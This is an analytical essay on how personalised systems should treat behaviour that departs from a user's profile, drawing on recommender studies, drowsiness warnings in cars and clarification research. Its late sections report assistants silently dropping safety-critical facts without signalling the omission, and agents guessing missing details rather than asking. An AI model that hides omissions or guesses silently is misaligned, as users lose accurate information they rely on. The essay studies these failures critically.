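The datasets come from online shops. After filtering, Diginetica had 571 users with 12,146 interactions, and RetailRocket had 4,249 users with 230,817. A third, Cosmetics, had 17,268 users and more than 2.5 million interactions. For the two smaller datasets, Do and colleagues kept people with at least three sessions, set aside each person's last two, and used one for tuning and the other for testing. Each model ranked every item in the shop. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. A model gets 1 if the item the person clicked is at the top of its list, 1/2 if it is second,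 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and the score is the average of these values.

| Model | What it uses | Diginetica | RetailRocket | Cosmetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | Lasting profile | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.018 |
| GRU4Rec | Current session | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.157 |
| HGRU4Rec | Current and earlier sessions | 0.119 | 0.233 | 0.076 |
| CoVE, combining scores | Both, with learned weights | 0.411 | 0.337 | 0.164 |
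| CoVE, combining descriptions | Both, with learned weights | 0.376 | 0.341 | 0.165 |

A shop that had to choose between the current session and the user's history should choose the session. Adding history to a model does not automatically improve it. HGRU4Rec, a version of GRU4Rec with a second layer that summarises the user's earlier visits, did worse than the original on all three datasets.

CoVE beat every individual model on this measure. It led the best of them by 20% on Diginetica, 27% on RetailRocket and 5% on Cosmetics. The runner-up on Diginetica was BERT4Rec, another session-based model. The learned weights contributed to this lead. When Do and colleagues gave the experts equal weights, the result for the version that combines the experts' scores fell from 0.411 to 0.386 on Diginetica and from 0.337 to 0.285 on RetailRocket. They also tried ChatGPT-4o in place of the gate, and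 it simply averaged the experts' scores.

How much of the lead comes from history is less clear, because much of it seems to come from combining two different models, whether or not either uses the user's past behaviour. On Diginetica, the version that combines scores reached 0.404 with only the two short-term experts and 0.411 with all four. On RetailRocket, the version that combines descriptions reached 0.340 with the two short-term experts and 0.341 with its best pair, GRU4Rec and BPR. The exception was on Diginetica, where the version that combines descriptions reached only 0.157 with the two short-term experts but 0.376 with GRU4Rec and FPMC.

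These tests also put history at a disadvantage because their users had so little of it. Users averaged 4.7 sessions on Diginetica and 5.8 on RetailRocket, and two of those were set aside. Earlier visits rarely show that someone now wants a kettle, whereas an assistant would learn far more from a record of three years of a user's dinners.

### Separating what changed from what stayed the same

Mixtures of this kind apply a single weight to the user's whole history. Wang and colleagues, who described the pregnant customer who still liked seafood, instead tried to update each part of the profile separately.

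Their system, CDR, divides a user's history into a few consecutive periods with equal numbers of interactions, and assumes that tastes are stable within each. A neural network infers hidden circumstances, such as a higher income, from what the user bought in each period. A second network combines these circumstances with the user's tastes in the previous period to estimate their tastes in the current one. Earlier tastes thus carry over unless new purchases suggest that something has changed.

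CDR also learns which tastes affect which kinds of item. It sorts both into categories, and training penalises connections between them so that CDR keeps only the useful ones. If a user's taste in toys changes, CDR changes its predictions for toys but not for seafood. A further penalty discourages CDR from learning connections that work well in one period but badly in the others.

Wang and colleagues tested CDR on restaurant reviews from Yelp and on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They trained it on the first 80% of each person's positive ratings and tested it on the last 10%. They measured the share of those final items that appeared in the system's top ten recommendations. The table compares CDR with the best of 11 other systems on each dataset.

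| Dataset | Best other system | CDR | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 4.4% | 5.3% | 19% |
| Books | 5.6% | 7.2% | 28% |
| Electronics | 5.1% | 6.5% | 27% |

The value of tracking change depended on the domain. On Yelp, a system that kept a person's various tastes separate but ignored the order of events did about as well as the best system that used the order. For books, the systems that used the order did much better. Wang and colleagues conclude that tastes shift more in books and electronics than in restaurants. In terms of the formula, q differs from one product to another, so using the same weight for every product would be wrong even for a single user.

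CDR had to predict what people would like in a period it had not seen. Using their most recent tastes worked better than averaging the predictions from all the earlier periods. This supports giving more weight to recent tastes, but those tastes were built up from the whole history, with each period correcting the one before.

The experiment does not fully support the word "causal". Wang and colleagues drew the causal diagram themselves, and nobody checked whether the customers whose circumstances had apparently changed were pregnant, better paid or neither. The results show that a system built on the diagram's assumptions predicts later purchases better, but not that it has found the reasons for those purchases.

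### What happened when Pinterest added recent actions

All the comparisons so far used records of past behaviour. Platforms can also run live tests, in which some users get a new system and others keep the old one. *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test at Pinterest, where people save images, called pins, to their own boards.

Pinterest already calculated a long-term profile of each user once a day from their past actions. TransAct added the user's latest 100 actions as they happened. For each action, it recorded the time, the pin's content, and what the user did with the pin, so that hiding a pin counted differently from saving one. A neural network compared these actions with every pin that might appear in the user's home feed. The ranking system used the result together with the long-term profile.

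In the live test, 1.5% of home feed visitors got TransAct and another 1.5% got the same ranking system without the recent actions. People with TransAct saved 11% more pins from the home feed, hid 10% fewer and spent 2% more time on Pinterest. Among those who had not saved a pin in the previous 28 days, the increase in saves was 17%. Xia and colleagues attribute this larger increase to how little history these people had, which made the system depend more on what they were doing at the time.

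When Pinterest did not retrain the new system, the gain in saves was large on the first day but gradually fell to a lower level over two weeks. The system still received each user's latest actions, but the general patterns it used to predict the next action, learned from two weeks of data before the test, had gone out of date. Pinterest found that retraining the model from scratch twice a week kept saves stable, so a system that relies more on the present needs more maintenance.

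It also cut the number of broad interests in a user's feed, such as art or sport, by 2% to 3%, because the system concentrated on whatever the user had just been looking at. Xia and colleagues countered this by hiding a random stretch of the most recent actions, up to 24 hours, during training. This in effect restored some weight to history, because the system had to learn to predict from slightly older behaviour as well, and the loss of variety shrank to 1%.

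Both groups in the live test had the long-term profile, so the test measured only what recent actions add to history. The only evidence on what history adds to recent actions is an offline comparison, in which Xia and colleagues removed one component at a time and counted how many of the top three pins the user had saved.

| Component removed | Saved pins in the top three | Hidden pins in the top three |
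|---|---|---|
| Long-term profile | 2.5% fewer | 3.6% more |
| Latest 100 actions | 8.6% fewer | 17.5% more |

Recent actions mattered more, but the long-term profile still improved the ranking. The 100 actions treated as recent may cover several visits, so some of them could also count as history.

Pinterest has since used more of each user's history. *TransAct V2* (2025) combines real-time actions with a record of the user's actions over their whole time on the site, and live tests again found a significant rise in engagement. Long records take up a lot of storage and are slow to process, so the engineers had to redesign the software to use them. Their changes made a typical response about 100 times faster than in the unoptimised version. Designers of some other systems may have left out long histories because they were hard to store and process, rather than because they weren't useful.

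### Clicks on what the recommender chose to show

Nearly all of this evidence is open to a serious objection, which is that people can click only on what the recommender shows them. Koren cites a figure that 60% of Netflix's rentals came from recommendations. Ratings from such a service partly reflect the old system's predictions about its customers.

An accuracy test on logged clicks can overstate how well a user's history predicts what they like now. Suppose a viewer who used to prefer comedies now likes war films just as much, and clicks on one in ten of whatever appears. The recommender still uses the old profile and shows nine comedies for every war film, so the log will contain nine clicks on comedies for every click on a war film. A model that always predicts "comedy" will be correct for about 90% of the clicks, although the viewer no longer prefers comedies. The test would therefore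 count a real change in taste as noise.

The bias can also favour session-based models. Many shops display similar products beside the one a customer has just opened. If the customer clicks on one of these, a session-based model that predicted the click scores well, though it may only have learned how the shop arranges its pages. This could explain part of GRU4Rec's lead over the long-term models. Offline accuracy favours models that predict the behaviour the old system encouraged, so it is weak evidence for either side unless the researchers know how that system worked.

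Pinterest deals with a small part of the problem. In a very small share of visits, it shuffles the pins before displaying them, and Xia and colleagues used only those visits for their offline tests. Shuffling removes the advantage a pin gets from being near the top. But an earlier stage had already reduced billions of candidates to thousands using, among other things, the user's known interests, so a pin about something entirely new to the user may never have reached the shuffle.

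Live tests are more convincing because the two groups see different recommendations, so a new system gets no credit for predicting what the old one would have shown. The 11% rise in saves is good evidence that the long-term profile alone had been missing things people wanted. But a save shows only that a user preferred a pin to the others on display, and some would argue that a long record reflects a person's considered aims better than a burst of saving does.

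A platform could measure how much weight history deserves by filling a small, random share of recommendation slots with items chosen without any profile, then checking which model best predicts the clicks on them. A viewer who had moved on to war films would then have a fair chance to show it. But most of these items would interest nobody, so the platform could show each user only a few, and evidence about any one person would accumulate slowly.

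## The view that a departure may be a warning about the person's state, and the evidence from driver monitoring

Recommender systems treat unusual behaviour as evidence about taste, and the open question is how much it should change the profile. Drowsiness warning systems in cars instead use a profile of how a person drives when fit to drive as a baseline. When the driving departs from it, the system alerts the driver and leaves the profile unchanged. If the system updated the profile, it would gradually learn to treat drifting towards the verge as normal for this driver, and would stop giving warnings as the danger increased.

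Treating a departure as a warning works in driver monitoring because people agree on which departures are harmful. Hardly anyone wants to fall asleep while driving, whereas a vegetarian who asks for beef may want it.

### Attention Assist step by step

Mercedes-Benz introduced its drowsiness warning, Attention Assist, in 2009. The account below draws on the company's description and on *Mercedes-Benz Attention Assist* (2011), an assessment by Euro NCAP, which safety-tests new cars in Europe.

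1. **Baseline.** The profile that the car computes at the start of each trip draws on more than 70 measurements, including speed, acceleration and the use of the pedals and indicators.
2. **Comparison.** The steering is the most telling of the current readings. An alert driver makes small adjustments all the time. A tired driver hardly steers for a while, then corrects suddenly and too far.
3. **Correction for conditions.** Crosswinds and uneven roads also force drivers to make abrupt corrections, so the system takes both into account. Euro NCAP warned that it might still mistake the effects of a very strong crosswind for drowsiness.
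4. **Warning.** The car sounds a tone and suggests a break. The driver can dismiss the message. If they drive on and still seem drowsy, the car repeats it after 15 minutes at the earliest.

Attention Assist does not brake or pull the car over. Euro NCAP stresses that drivers are responsible for taking a break and that the system cannot determine whether the break was long enough.

Mercedes-Benz reports that a German accident database contains no crash by one of its models due to overtiredness since the system became standard. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because official German figures attribute only 0.7% of injury accidents to overtiredness. At that rate, a random sample of 100 accidents would have an even chance of containing none, and Mercedes-Benz does not say how many of its cars are in the database. The official rate is probably far too low, since Euro NCAP attributed about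 20% of serious accidents in Europe to drowsiness. Euro NCAP estimated that a system like this could prevent 1,875 injury accidents a year, but that figure depends on an assumption about how many drivers would respond to the warning.

Steering also gives no sign of some dangerous episodes. Daza, Bergasa and colleagues (2014) point out in *Fusion of Optimized Indicators from Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* that a driver can fall asleep for a few seconds on a straight road without the car changing direction. They also criticise commercial systems for usually needing a training period with each person, which makes them unsuitable for occasional drivers. Attention Assist reduces this problem by building a new baseline on every trip, so someone who borrows the car gets one as quickly as its owner does, though neither has one for the first few minutes.

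### What EU law requires

Drowsiness warnings are now compulsory in new EU vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) contains the technical rules, which have applied since July 2022 to cars, vans, buses and lorries that can exceed 70 km/h. The regulation defines drowsiness using the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A system must warn the driver at level 8 (sleepy, with some effort to stay awake) and may warn at level 7 (sleepy, but with no effort to stay awake).

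The rules allow a learning phase, with no maximum length, in which the system adjusts to the driver. The approval test ignores results from the learning phase or from the first 30 minutes, whichever is shorter. If a system needed two hours to learn, its misses would count from the 31st minute. A system may warn the driver while it is still learning, and the learning phase then ends.

The pass mark is low. In a test with at least ten people, a system must detect more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average, or 35% if the test is on an open road. A manufacturer can instead show that the lower end of the confidence interval for its detection rate is above 20%. The Commission says that the technology is still immature and that the requirements have to be attainable.

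The regulation sets no limit on false alarms. It requires manufacturers to minimise errors, but only detected and missed episodes affect the score, so a system that warned every driver every few minutes would score 100%. A car can therefore meet the numerical standard and still give so many false alarms that its driver learns to ignore the warnings.

The regulation also requires systems to work without biometric information, including facial recognition, but it lets manufacturers use physiological measurements as additional evidence of drowsiness. This suggests that the Commission is more concerned about identifying people than about measuring them. The rules do not mention keeping a driver's baseline from one trip to the next, but this is difficult without biometrics because the car has no reliable way to identify the driver. It could use the key or a name the driver picks on the dashboard,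 but couples share keys and people forget to change the name.

A second rule lets the system keep only the data it needs to function. A manufacturer could argue that a stored baseline is necessary, but Attention Assist works without one.

### Tests of personal baselines

The argument for a personal baseline is that the same reading can mean different things in different people. For example, one driver may steer when rested much as another does when half asleep.

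Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting artificial neural networks to a specific driver enhances detection and prediction of drowsiness*, tested whether adapting a network to a driver improves its results. In their study, 21 people each drove a simulator for 110 minutes on a monotonous road. They trained neural networks on 20 of the drivers, adapted them with the first 1 to 30 minutes of data from the remaining driver, and tested them on the rest of that driver's trip, repeating this for all 21. Adaptation helped with every driver. Overall, it improved the detection of drowsiness by roughly 80% and the prediction of when a driver would become moderately drowsy by roughly 40%.

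This is a fair test because the networks were trained on earlier minutes and tested on later ones. But adapting a network in this way normally requires someone to rate the new driver's drowsiness during those first minutes, and an ordinary car has nobody to do so.

The evidence from real driving is similar but more limited. Liang, Horrey and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction of drowsiness events in night shift workers during morning driving*, had 16 night-shift workers drive on a closed test track, once after a night's sleep and once after a shift. They tried to predict two signs of drowsiness: wheels touching a lane marking and brief episodes of sleep visible in brain waves. Both predictions improved when the model took into account which person was driving. However, there were only 60 minutes with a sleep episode and 112 with a lane crossing. One driver accounted for 26 of the lane crossings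 and another for just one, so the model may have gained accuracy by learning who tended to drift.

*Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, an April 2026 preprint by Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, reports on four men who supervised a partly automated car on public highways. A wristband recorded their pulse, sweating, skin temperature and movement. Models trained on a single driver classified that driver's state correctly 92.68% of the time, compared with 54% for models trained on several drivers.

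Two features of the method exaggerate this gap. The first is how the researchers divided the data. Each sample covered 30 seconds and a new one began every 3 seconds, so neighbouring samples shared 27 seconds. The researchers assigned samples at random, with 70% going to training, so a typical test sample had a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A model can do well on such a test by matching samples to training samples from almost the same stretch of driving.

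The comparison is also uneven, because the 54% comes from pooled models tested on a driver who was not in their training data. When the driver was included, pooled models reached 82% to 91%, only 4 to 11 points below the personal models.

*Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* (Fernandez-Matellan, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version, published in July by the same four researchers. The preprint describes one intensive session per driver. The journal version has exactly the same number of samples but attributes them to 18 sessions, nine of them with the main driver. This allowed a stricter test, in which the model classified a whole session that had been kept entirely out of its training data. The table compares the results for the main driver.

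| Training data | Preprint, random split | Journal version, whole sessions held out |
|---|---|---|
| This driver only | 88% | 60% |
| This driver and others | 82–84% | 54% |
| Others only | 58% | 50% |

The personal model still did best, but its lead over the model trained on other people fell from 30 points to 10. Something other than the random split must explain most of the drop from 88% to 60%, but it is unclear what. When Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues tried a random split, they got 60.2%, almost the same as the 59.3% for held-out sessions. Overlap can inflate results, and the random split gave about 90% with 120-second samples, but both papers used 30-second samples for their main results.

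The remaining 10-point lead is weak evidence because it comes from seven sessions with one driver, and the personal model's accuracy in those sessions ranged from 42% to 84%.

Neither version measured drowsiness. The four "states" were phases of a script: sitting in the parked car, driving manually, looking away or moving the head while the car steered, and changing lanes or reacting to a sudden noise. Wrist movement alone classified 53% of samples correctly, so the models were partly recognising scripted actions. The preprint called these phases levels of awareness, but the journal version dropped that claim.

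### Detecting drowsiness without a baseline

*DrowsyDG-Phys* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained on other people can be useful for detecting a driver's drowsiness, which means drowsiness does not look completely different in each person. The model uses heart signals, skin conductance and breathing, and needs no data from the driver it monitors. During training, it learns to place drowsy samples from different experiments close together and far from alert ones. It also learns to ignore small shifts in timing, and it disregards samples whose labels look implausible, because people do not always rate their own sleepiness reliably.

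The model was right 88% of the time about new people from an experiment it had trained on, and about 79% of the time about people from a new experiment. Besides the people, a new experiment changes the equipment, the method of rating drowsiness and its cause. The four experiments made people drowsy with a warm or stuffy cabin, too little sleep, mental effort and a monotonous road. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) found that bodily signs of drowsiness differ significantly with its cause. This is also a problem for personal baselines, because a record of a driver's alert readings cannot show whether boredom and lack of sleep will change them in the same way.

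In the monotonous-road experiment, DrowsyDG-Phys was 82% accurate overall but labelled 43% of the alert samples as drowsy. About three-quarters of the samples were drowsy, so a system that always answered "drowsy" would have been 76% accurate. The results are also somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the test data was highest and, in the experiments where people rated their own drowsiness, left out the borderline level 6.

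They did not test a personal baseline, which might have removed many of these false alarms. The practical case for a general model is that it works from the first minute with any driver, while personal data are scarce. Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues recorded 26 sessions with their main driver but could use only nine. The other three drivers provided two to four usable sessions each, too few to test a personal model reliably. Cutting a session into more overlapping samples does not help, because the samples all come from the same day and the same traffic.

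Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues suggest starting with a general model and adapting it as data about the driver accumulate. Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues did this within a single trip, and their study is the best evidence that a baseline helps.

### How unusual is unusual enough?

A system with a baseline still needs a rule for how large a departure should be before it counts. Chan, Badescu and Lin (2025), in *Assessing Driving Risk Through Unsupervised Detection of Anomalies in Telematics Time Series*, fitted a separate model to each driver's speed, forward acceleration and sideways acceleration, using data from rental cars in Australia. Each model assumes that the driver moves between several hidden states, which might correspond to cruising or stop-and-go traffic. From the readings so far, it calculates how likely each possible next reading is. It then expresses the actual reading as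 a distance from what it expected:

z = Φ⁻¹(probability of a reading no higher than the actual one)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reading exactly in the middle of the expected range has a z of 0. Chan and colleagues flag a moment when z is 3 or higher, or −3 or lower, and score each trip by the share of moments they flag.

If the model fits the driver well, the bell curve gives the share of normal driving that any threshold will flag. The table assumes one reading per second, and its last column also assumes that drowsiness shifts every reading by two standard deviations.

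| Threshold | Normal moments flagged | Flags per hour of normal driving | Drowsy moments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 164 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 45 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 10 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.2 | 2% |

No threshold in the table would work if the car chimed at every flag. At a threshold of 3, an alert driver would hear ten chimes an hour, and at 4, the car would miss 98% of drowsy moments. Counting flags over a longer period works much better. With a threshold of 3, ten minutes of normal driving would produce about two flags and ten minutes of drowsy driving about 95, so a system that chimed only after 20 flags in ten minutes would rarely be wrong.

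That calculation treats each second as independent of the last, but in real driving they are related. A gusty bridge or a stretch of roadworks could produce 20 flags in a row from an alert driver. This is why Attention Assist needs its correction for crosswinds and road surface.

A flag also doesn't show why the departure happened. Chan and colleagues set out to detect any abnormal driving, whether the driver is tired, drunk or aggressive. In their best result, the scores ranked a random trip with an accident above a random trip without one 86% of the time. Such scores can help find risky trips, but they aren't enough to choose the right advice, since suggesting a coffee stop would be wrong if the driver is drunk.

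### A driver who is tired from the start

Chan and colleagues assume that most of the driving their models learn from is normal. A baseline from the first few minutes of a trip depends on the same assumption, which fails if the driver sets off tired.

Suppose a driver's position in the lane varies by 20 cm when they are fresh and by 35 cm when they are drowsy, and the car warns them when the variation reaches one and a half times the baseline it measured at the start of the drive. If the driver starts fresh, the limit is 30 cm, and the car warns them when they become drowsy. If they start drowsy, the limit is about 53 cm, and they could drive home in the same dangerous state without a warning because their driving still matches the baseline.

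Many of the drivers at greatest risk are already drowsy when they start their trips. In the study by Liang and colleagues, seven of the 16 drives after a night shift ended early because of safety concerns or loss of control, while none of the drives after a night's sleep did. The researchers had a good baseline for each person only because they had arranged a separate, rested drive.

The EU approval test would not reveal the problem. It counts a miss only when the driver's rating reaches level 8 after being below it. A driver who starts at level 8 and never gets a warning does not count as a miss, and the manufacturer can leave that driver out of the results.

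One remedy is a fixed limit for every driver, so that a car swinging 35 cm either way triggers a warning whatever the baseline. Another is to use evidence that does not depend on the baseline, such as the time of day and the length of the journey, both of which the 2011 version of Attention Assist took into account. Journey length is a poor sign of fatigue, however, in a night-shift worker who is only a few minutes into the drive home at 7 a.m. The most direct remedy would be to store a baseline from earlier, rested trips, but the EU rules on identification and data retention make this difficult.

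### What carries over to assistants

An AI assistant with memory does not have this last difficulty, because users normally sign in. In principle, it could compare a user's recent messages with their usual ones, as Attention Assist does with steering. Suppose someone who normally sends cheerful messages at lunchtime starts sending curt, hopeless ones at four in the morning. A reader who did not know the user might not find any of the messages alarming, but the change could be a sign of distress.

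A baseline could also reduce false alarms, which matter a great deal when the condition is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that one conversation in 1,000 comes from somebody in acute distress, and that a detector using only the current conversation catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others. About 4% of its flags would be correct. If users' histories cut the rate of false flags to 0.5%, for example by showing that a user writes crime novels, about 15% would be correct. The assistant would still be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

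Researchers cannot test such a detector as thoroughly as a drowsiness warning. For a drowsiness warning, they can keep volunteers awake, put them in a simulator and ask how sleepy they are every five minutes, but it would be unethical to drive people to despair to test an assistant. Conversation is also harder to interpret than steering. Tired drivers tend to steer badly in similar ways, but a sudden run of questions about death could come from a bereaved person, a philosophy student or someone in danger.

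Personalised assistants can also have a bad baseline. If a user was already depressed when they started using the app, their profile will be full of bleak messages, and a system that looked only for departures would find nothing unusual. Assistants therefore need the equivalent of a fixed limit. If a user writes that they want to die, the assistant should respond with the same care whether it is the first such message or the fiftieth. The profile can be a reason to look more closely at an ambiguous message, but the assistant should never use it to dismiss a clear one.

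Designers would also have to decide what the assistant does after it detects a departure. Attention Assist gives a warning and leaves the driver in control, but an assistant can also refuse the request. If it withheld a recipe because the user seemed unlike themselves, it would be acting on a guess about the user's state that, on the figures above, is usually wrong. Unless the help itself could be dangerous, the closer equivalent of Attention Assist's coffee-cup warning is to help as usual and add a sentence of concern.

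### Surveillance, and who receives the warning

A system must record a good deal of usual behaviour before it can recognise unusual behaviour, and other people may find that record useful. Chan and colleagues present their scores as a tool for insurers and fleet managers, who could use them to set prices or choose drivers for training. A departure that prompts a helpful warning could also raise the driver's premium. Conversations reveal far more than steering does, so employers, insurers or an abusive partner would be more tempted by an assistant's record of a user's moods.

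People may also resent having out-of-character behaviour treated as a symptom. If an assistant asked whether a user was all right because they had changed their religion or politics, it would be treating a considered decision as a lapse, and some users would learn to hide such changes from it.

Defenders of these systems can reply that a warning leaves the decision with the person. This is largely true in cars, where the driver can dismiss the message and carry on. The EU rules also require the system to work as a closed loop, which should keep its data from being used for other purposes. But the same rules limit the driver's choice, because drivers can switch off the warnings but not the monitoring, and the warnings normally come back on the next time they start the car.

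The reply also does not address what happens to the record after the warning, so it is convincing only if the warning goes to the user alone and the system keeps no more data than it needs. Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues note that training a personal model on one driver's data reduces the need to pool sensitive data from many people.

A departure from the profile does not by itself justify even a private warning. Drowsiness warnings are justified because drowsy driving kills people, including people outside the car, whether or not it is unusual for the driver. By that standard, an assistant should not comment on a user's new religion, however surprising it is. But if the same user asks at three in the morning for help with a furious resignation letter, the assistant can write the letter and suggest rereading it after some sleep.

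## The view that the system should ask or show its assumption

A system that follows the request, trusts the history or gives a warning has to work out for itself what a departure means, though the user could often explain it in seconds. If someone with three years of vegetarian recipes asks for "something for my sister's visit", more history would not show whether the sister eats meat, but the user can say.

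People who hold this view want the system to ask the user when it is unsure, or to show what it has assumed so that the user can correct it, instead of deciding silently. They don't want it to ask a question before every answer.

### When a question is worth its cost

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software that shares control with its user. One is to resolve important uncertainties by talking to the user, while considering how much a needless interruption would bother them. The paper's example is LookOut, a program that read the email on the screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was high.

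The same reasoning gives a rule for departures. Let p be the probability that the profile still holds for this request (how a system could estimate p is a separate problem). Suppose that a wrong guess costs 10 either way and a question costs 1. The system has three options:

- Follow the profile, which is wrong with probability 1 − p, for an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p).
- Set the profile aside, which is wrong with probability p, for an expected cost of 10 × p.
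- Ask, which costs 1 whatever p is, provided that the user gives the right answer.

Asking costs less than following the profile when p is below 0.9, and less than setting it aside when p is above 0.1. It is therefore the best option when p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If a question costs c and a wrong guess costs L, the general rule is to ask when

c / L < p < 1 − c / L

| Cost of a question | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask when p is between |
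|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% and 90% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% and 80% |
| 4 | 10 | 40% and 60% |
| 5 | 10 | Never |
| 1 | 100 | 1% and 99% |

The range in which the system should ask shrinks as questions become more annoying and widens as errors become more serious. It disappears once a question is half as bad as an error.

The two errors are often not equally serious, and the seriousness of each determines one end of the range. For example, if a user with a peanut allergy on file asks for satay, leaving out the peanuts by mistake inconveniences the user about as much as answering a question would. Asking therefore has no advantage over suggesting a peanut-free sauce with a note.

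The burden of a question also depends on when the system asks it. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in another task. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email than with a short one, and users could set the thresholds at which it asked or acted. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers people who supervise several tasks at once, where every question about one task takes attention that another may need. An agent can reduce the burden by continuing to work while it waits for an answer.

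Recent systems apply the same idea to language models. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it demands. In tests that included flight booking and medical diagnosis, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system might decide whether to ask a question. A language model lists several things the user could mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each possible question, the system simulates how a user with each intent would answer, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the downside of asking. A question that removes a lot of uncertainty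 is not worth asking if the system would do the same thing whatever the answer.

In a test on household tasks, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a system that always asked. The test shows that the method picks useful questions, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show that real people would welcome them.

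### Four ways to involve the user

A question before acting is only one way to avoid a silent decision.

| Form | Example | Suits cases where | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question before acting | "With meat or without?" | A mistake would be hard to undo | The user has to stop and reply |
| Stated assumption | "I kept this vegetarian." | The user can easily correct a mistake | The user may not notice it |
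| Two alternatives | A beef stew and a mushroom stew | Both answers are short | There is more to read |
| Later question about the profile | "Should I stop assuming you're vegetarian?" | The same doubt will affect many later answers | The user may not know yet |

Stating an assumption often inconveniences users less than asking a question, but this depends heavily on whether they read it. Suppose that reading "I kept this vegetarian" causes 0.1 units of inconvenience and typing a correction causes 2, while an uncorrected error still causes 10 and a question 1. If users always notice a wrong assumption, asking is better only when the likelier assumption has less than a 55% chance of being right. If they notice only half the time, that threshold rises to 85%.

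Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let simulated users correct an answer with little effort after receiving it. Their system often estimated that asking a question first would be no better than answering and waiting for a correction. This finding wouldn't apply to an agent that had already sent an email or paid for an order.

The assumption must also be specific. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how assistants answer when their memory contains the line "Prefers short, simple answers". The questions were about everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator, and for each one the user needed a few facts to stay safe or choose well. The stored line raised the share of answers missing at least one of these facts from 16% to 64% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% in Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers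 gave no sign that anything was missing.

Cahyono then tried a one-line instruction telling models to keep critical information and to say when they had left details out. In this test, the memory also described the user as anxious, and the user asked for a simple answer. Gemini's silent omissions fell from 54% of answers to 5%, but the share of its answers missing a critical fact fell only from 68% to 58%. Telling a user with an attached garage that the answer has been shortened is honest, but it doesn't warn them about carbon monoxide. In four of the five models, it worked better to have the model list the essential points before it saw the profile and then shorten the answer.

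Offering two alternatives is useful when nothing in the conversation settles which one the user wants. Two short recipes, for example, save the user a round of questions, though an agent that has to order one dinner can't offer both. When the circumstances do settle the answer, a model that offers both has avoided the decision. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests cases of this kind and excludes answers that offer both from its scores as hedging. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit left for coffee from the self-serve urn.

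Asking later lets the assistant handle tonight's request separately from the profile. Suppose a wrong guess about one dinner bothers the user as much as a question does. Asking about that dinner is then never worthwhile. But if a wrong profile entry would spoil the next 20 dinners, it would be 20 times as bad as a question, and asking about the profile is worthwhile when p is between 5% and 95%. Even then, the assistant would do well to wait until the user requests a second or third beef recipe, because those requests provide evidence without bothering the user, who may not have decided anything after the first.

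### Whether language models ask

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents a simulated iPhone, a record of 3,051 past events in its owner's life, and 130 requests that left something out. Every missing detail was either recoverable from the record or known only to the simulated user. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent could find the restaurant in past reservations but had to ask for the time and the number of guests.

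Claude Opus 5 did best, but it asked for only 44% of the details it could learn only by asking. It got everything right in 48% of tasks. Sometimes an agent recognised that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning, then decided not to. In other cases, the agent didn't notice that there was a choice to make, for example when it booked a flight for whatever dates the app had filled in.

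Requiring the agent to look for gaps and ask about them before it started made a large difference, but it also produced many needless questions.

| Agent | Necessary details it asked about | Requests for information that were necessary | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking when it chose to | 26% | 60% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with a question phase | 85% | 43% | 54% |
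| Qwen3.8-27B, asking when it chose to | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with a question phase | 69% | 61% | 35% |

A longer history did not make agents better at recognising what they still needed to ask. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B more of the user's history, it asked fewer needless questions, but the share of necessary details it asked about also fell, from 34% to 21%. A model with a rich profile may rely on it even for questions to which it is irrelevant. When the user's usual option was unavailable, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions. Ning and colleagues conclude that agents respond more readily to a visible obstacle than to uncertainty they must recognise themselves, and most departures involve that kind of uncertainty.

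An earlier test of older models suggests the same. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that an agent could complete from a user's history with tasks in which it also had to notice missing information and get it by asking the user or looking it up. Claude models averaged 46.0 on the first kind and 27.4 on the second, and DeepSeek models averaged 44.1 and 27.8. The second kind involves more steps, so reluctance to ask may not explain the whole difference.

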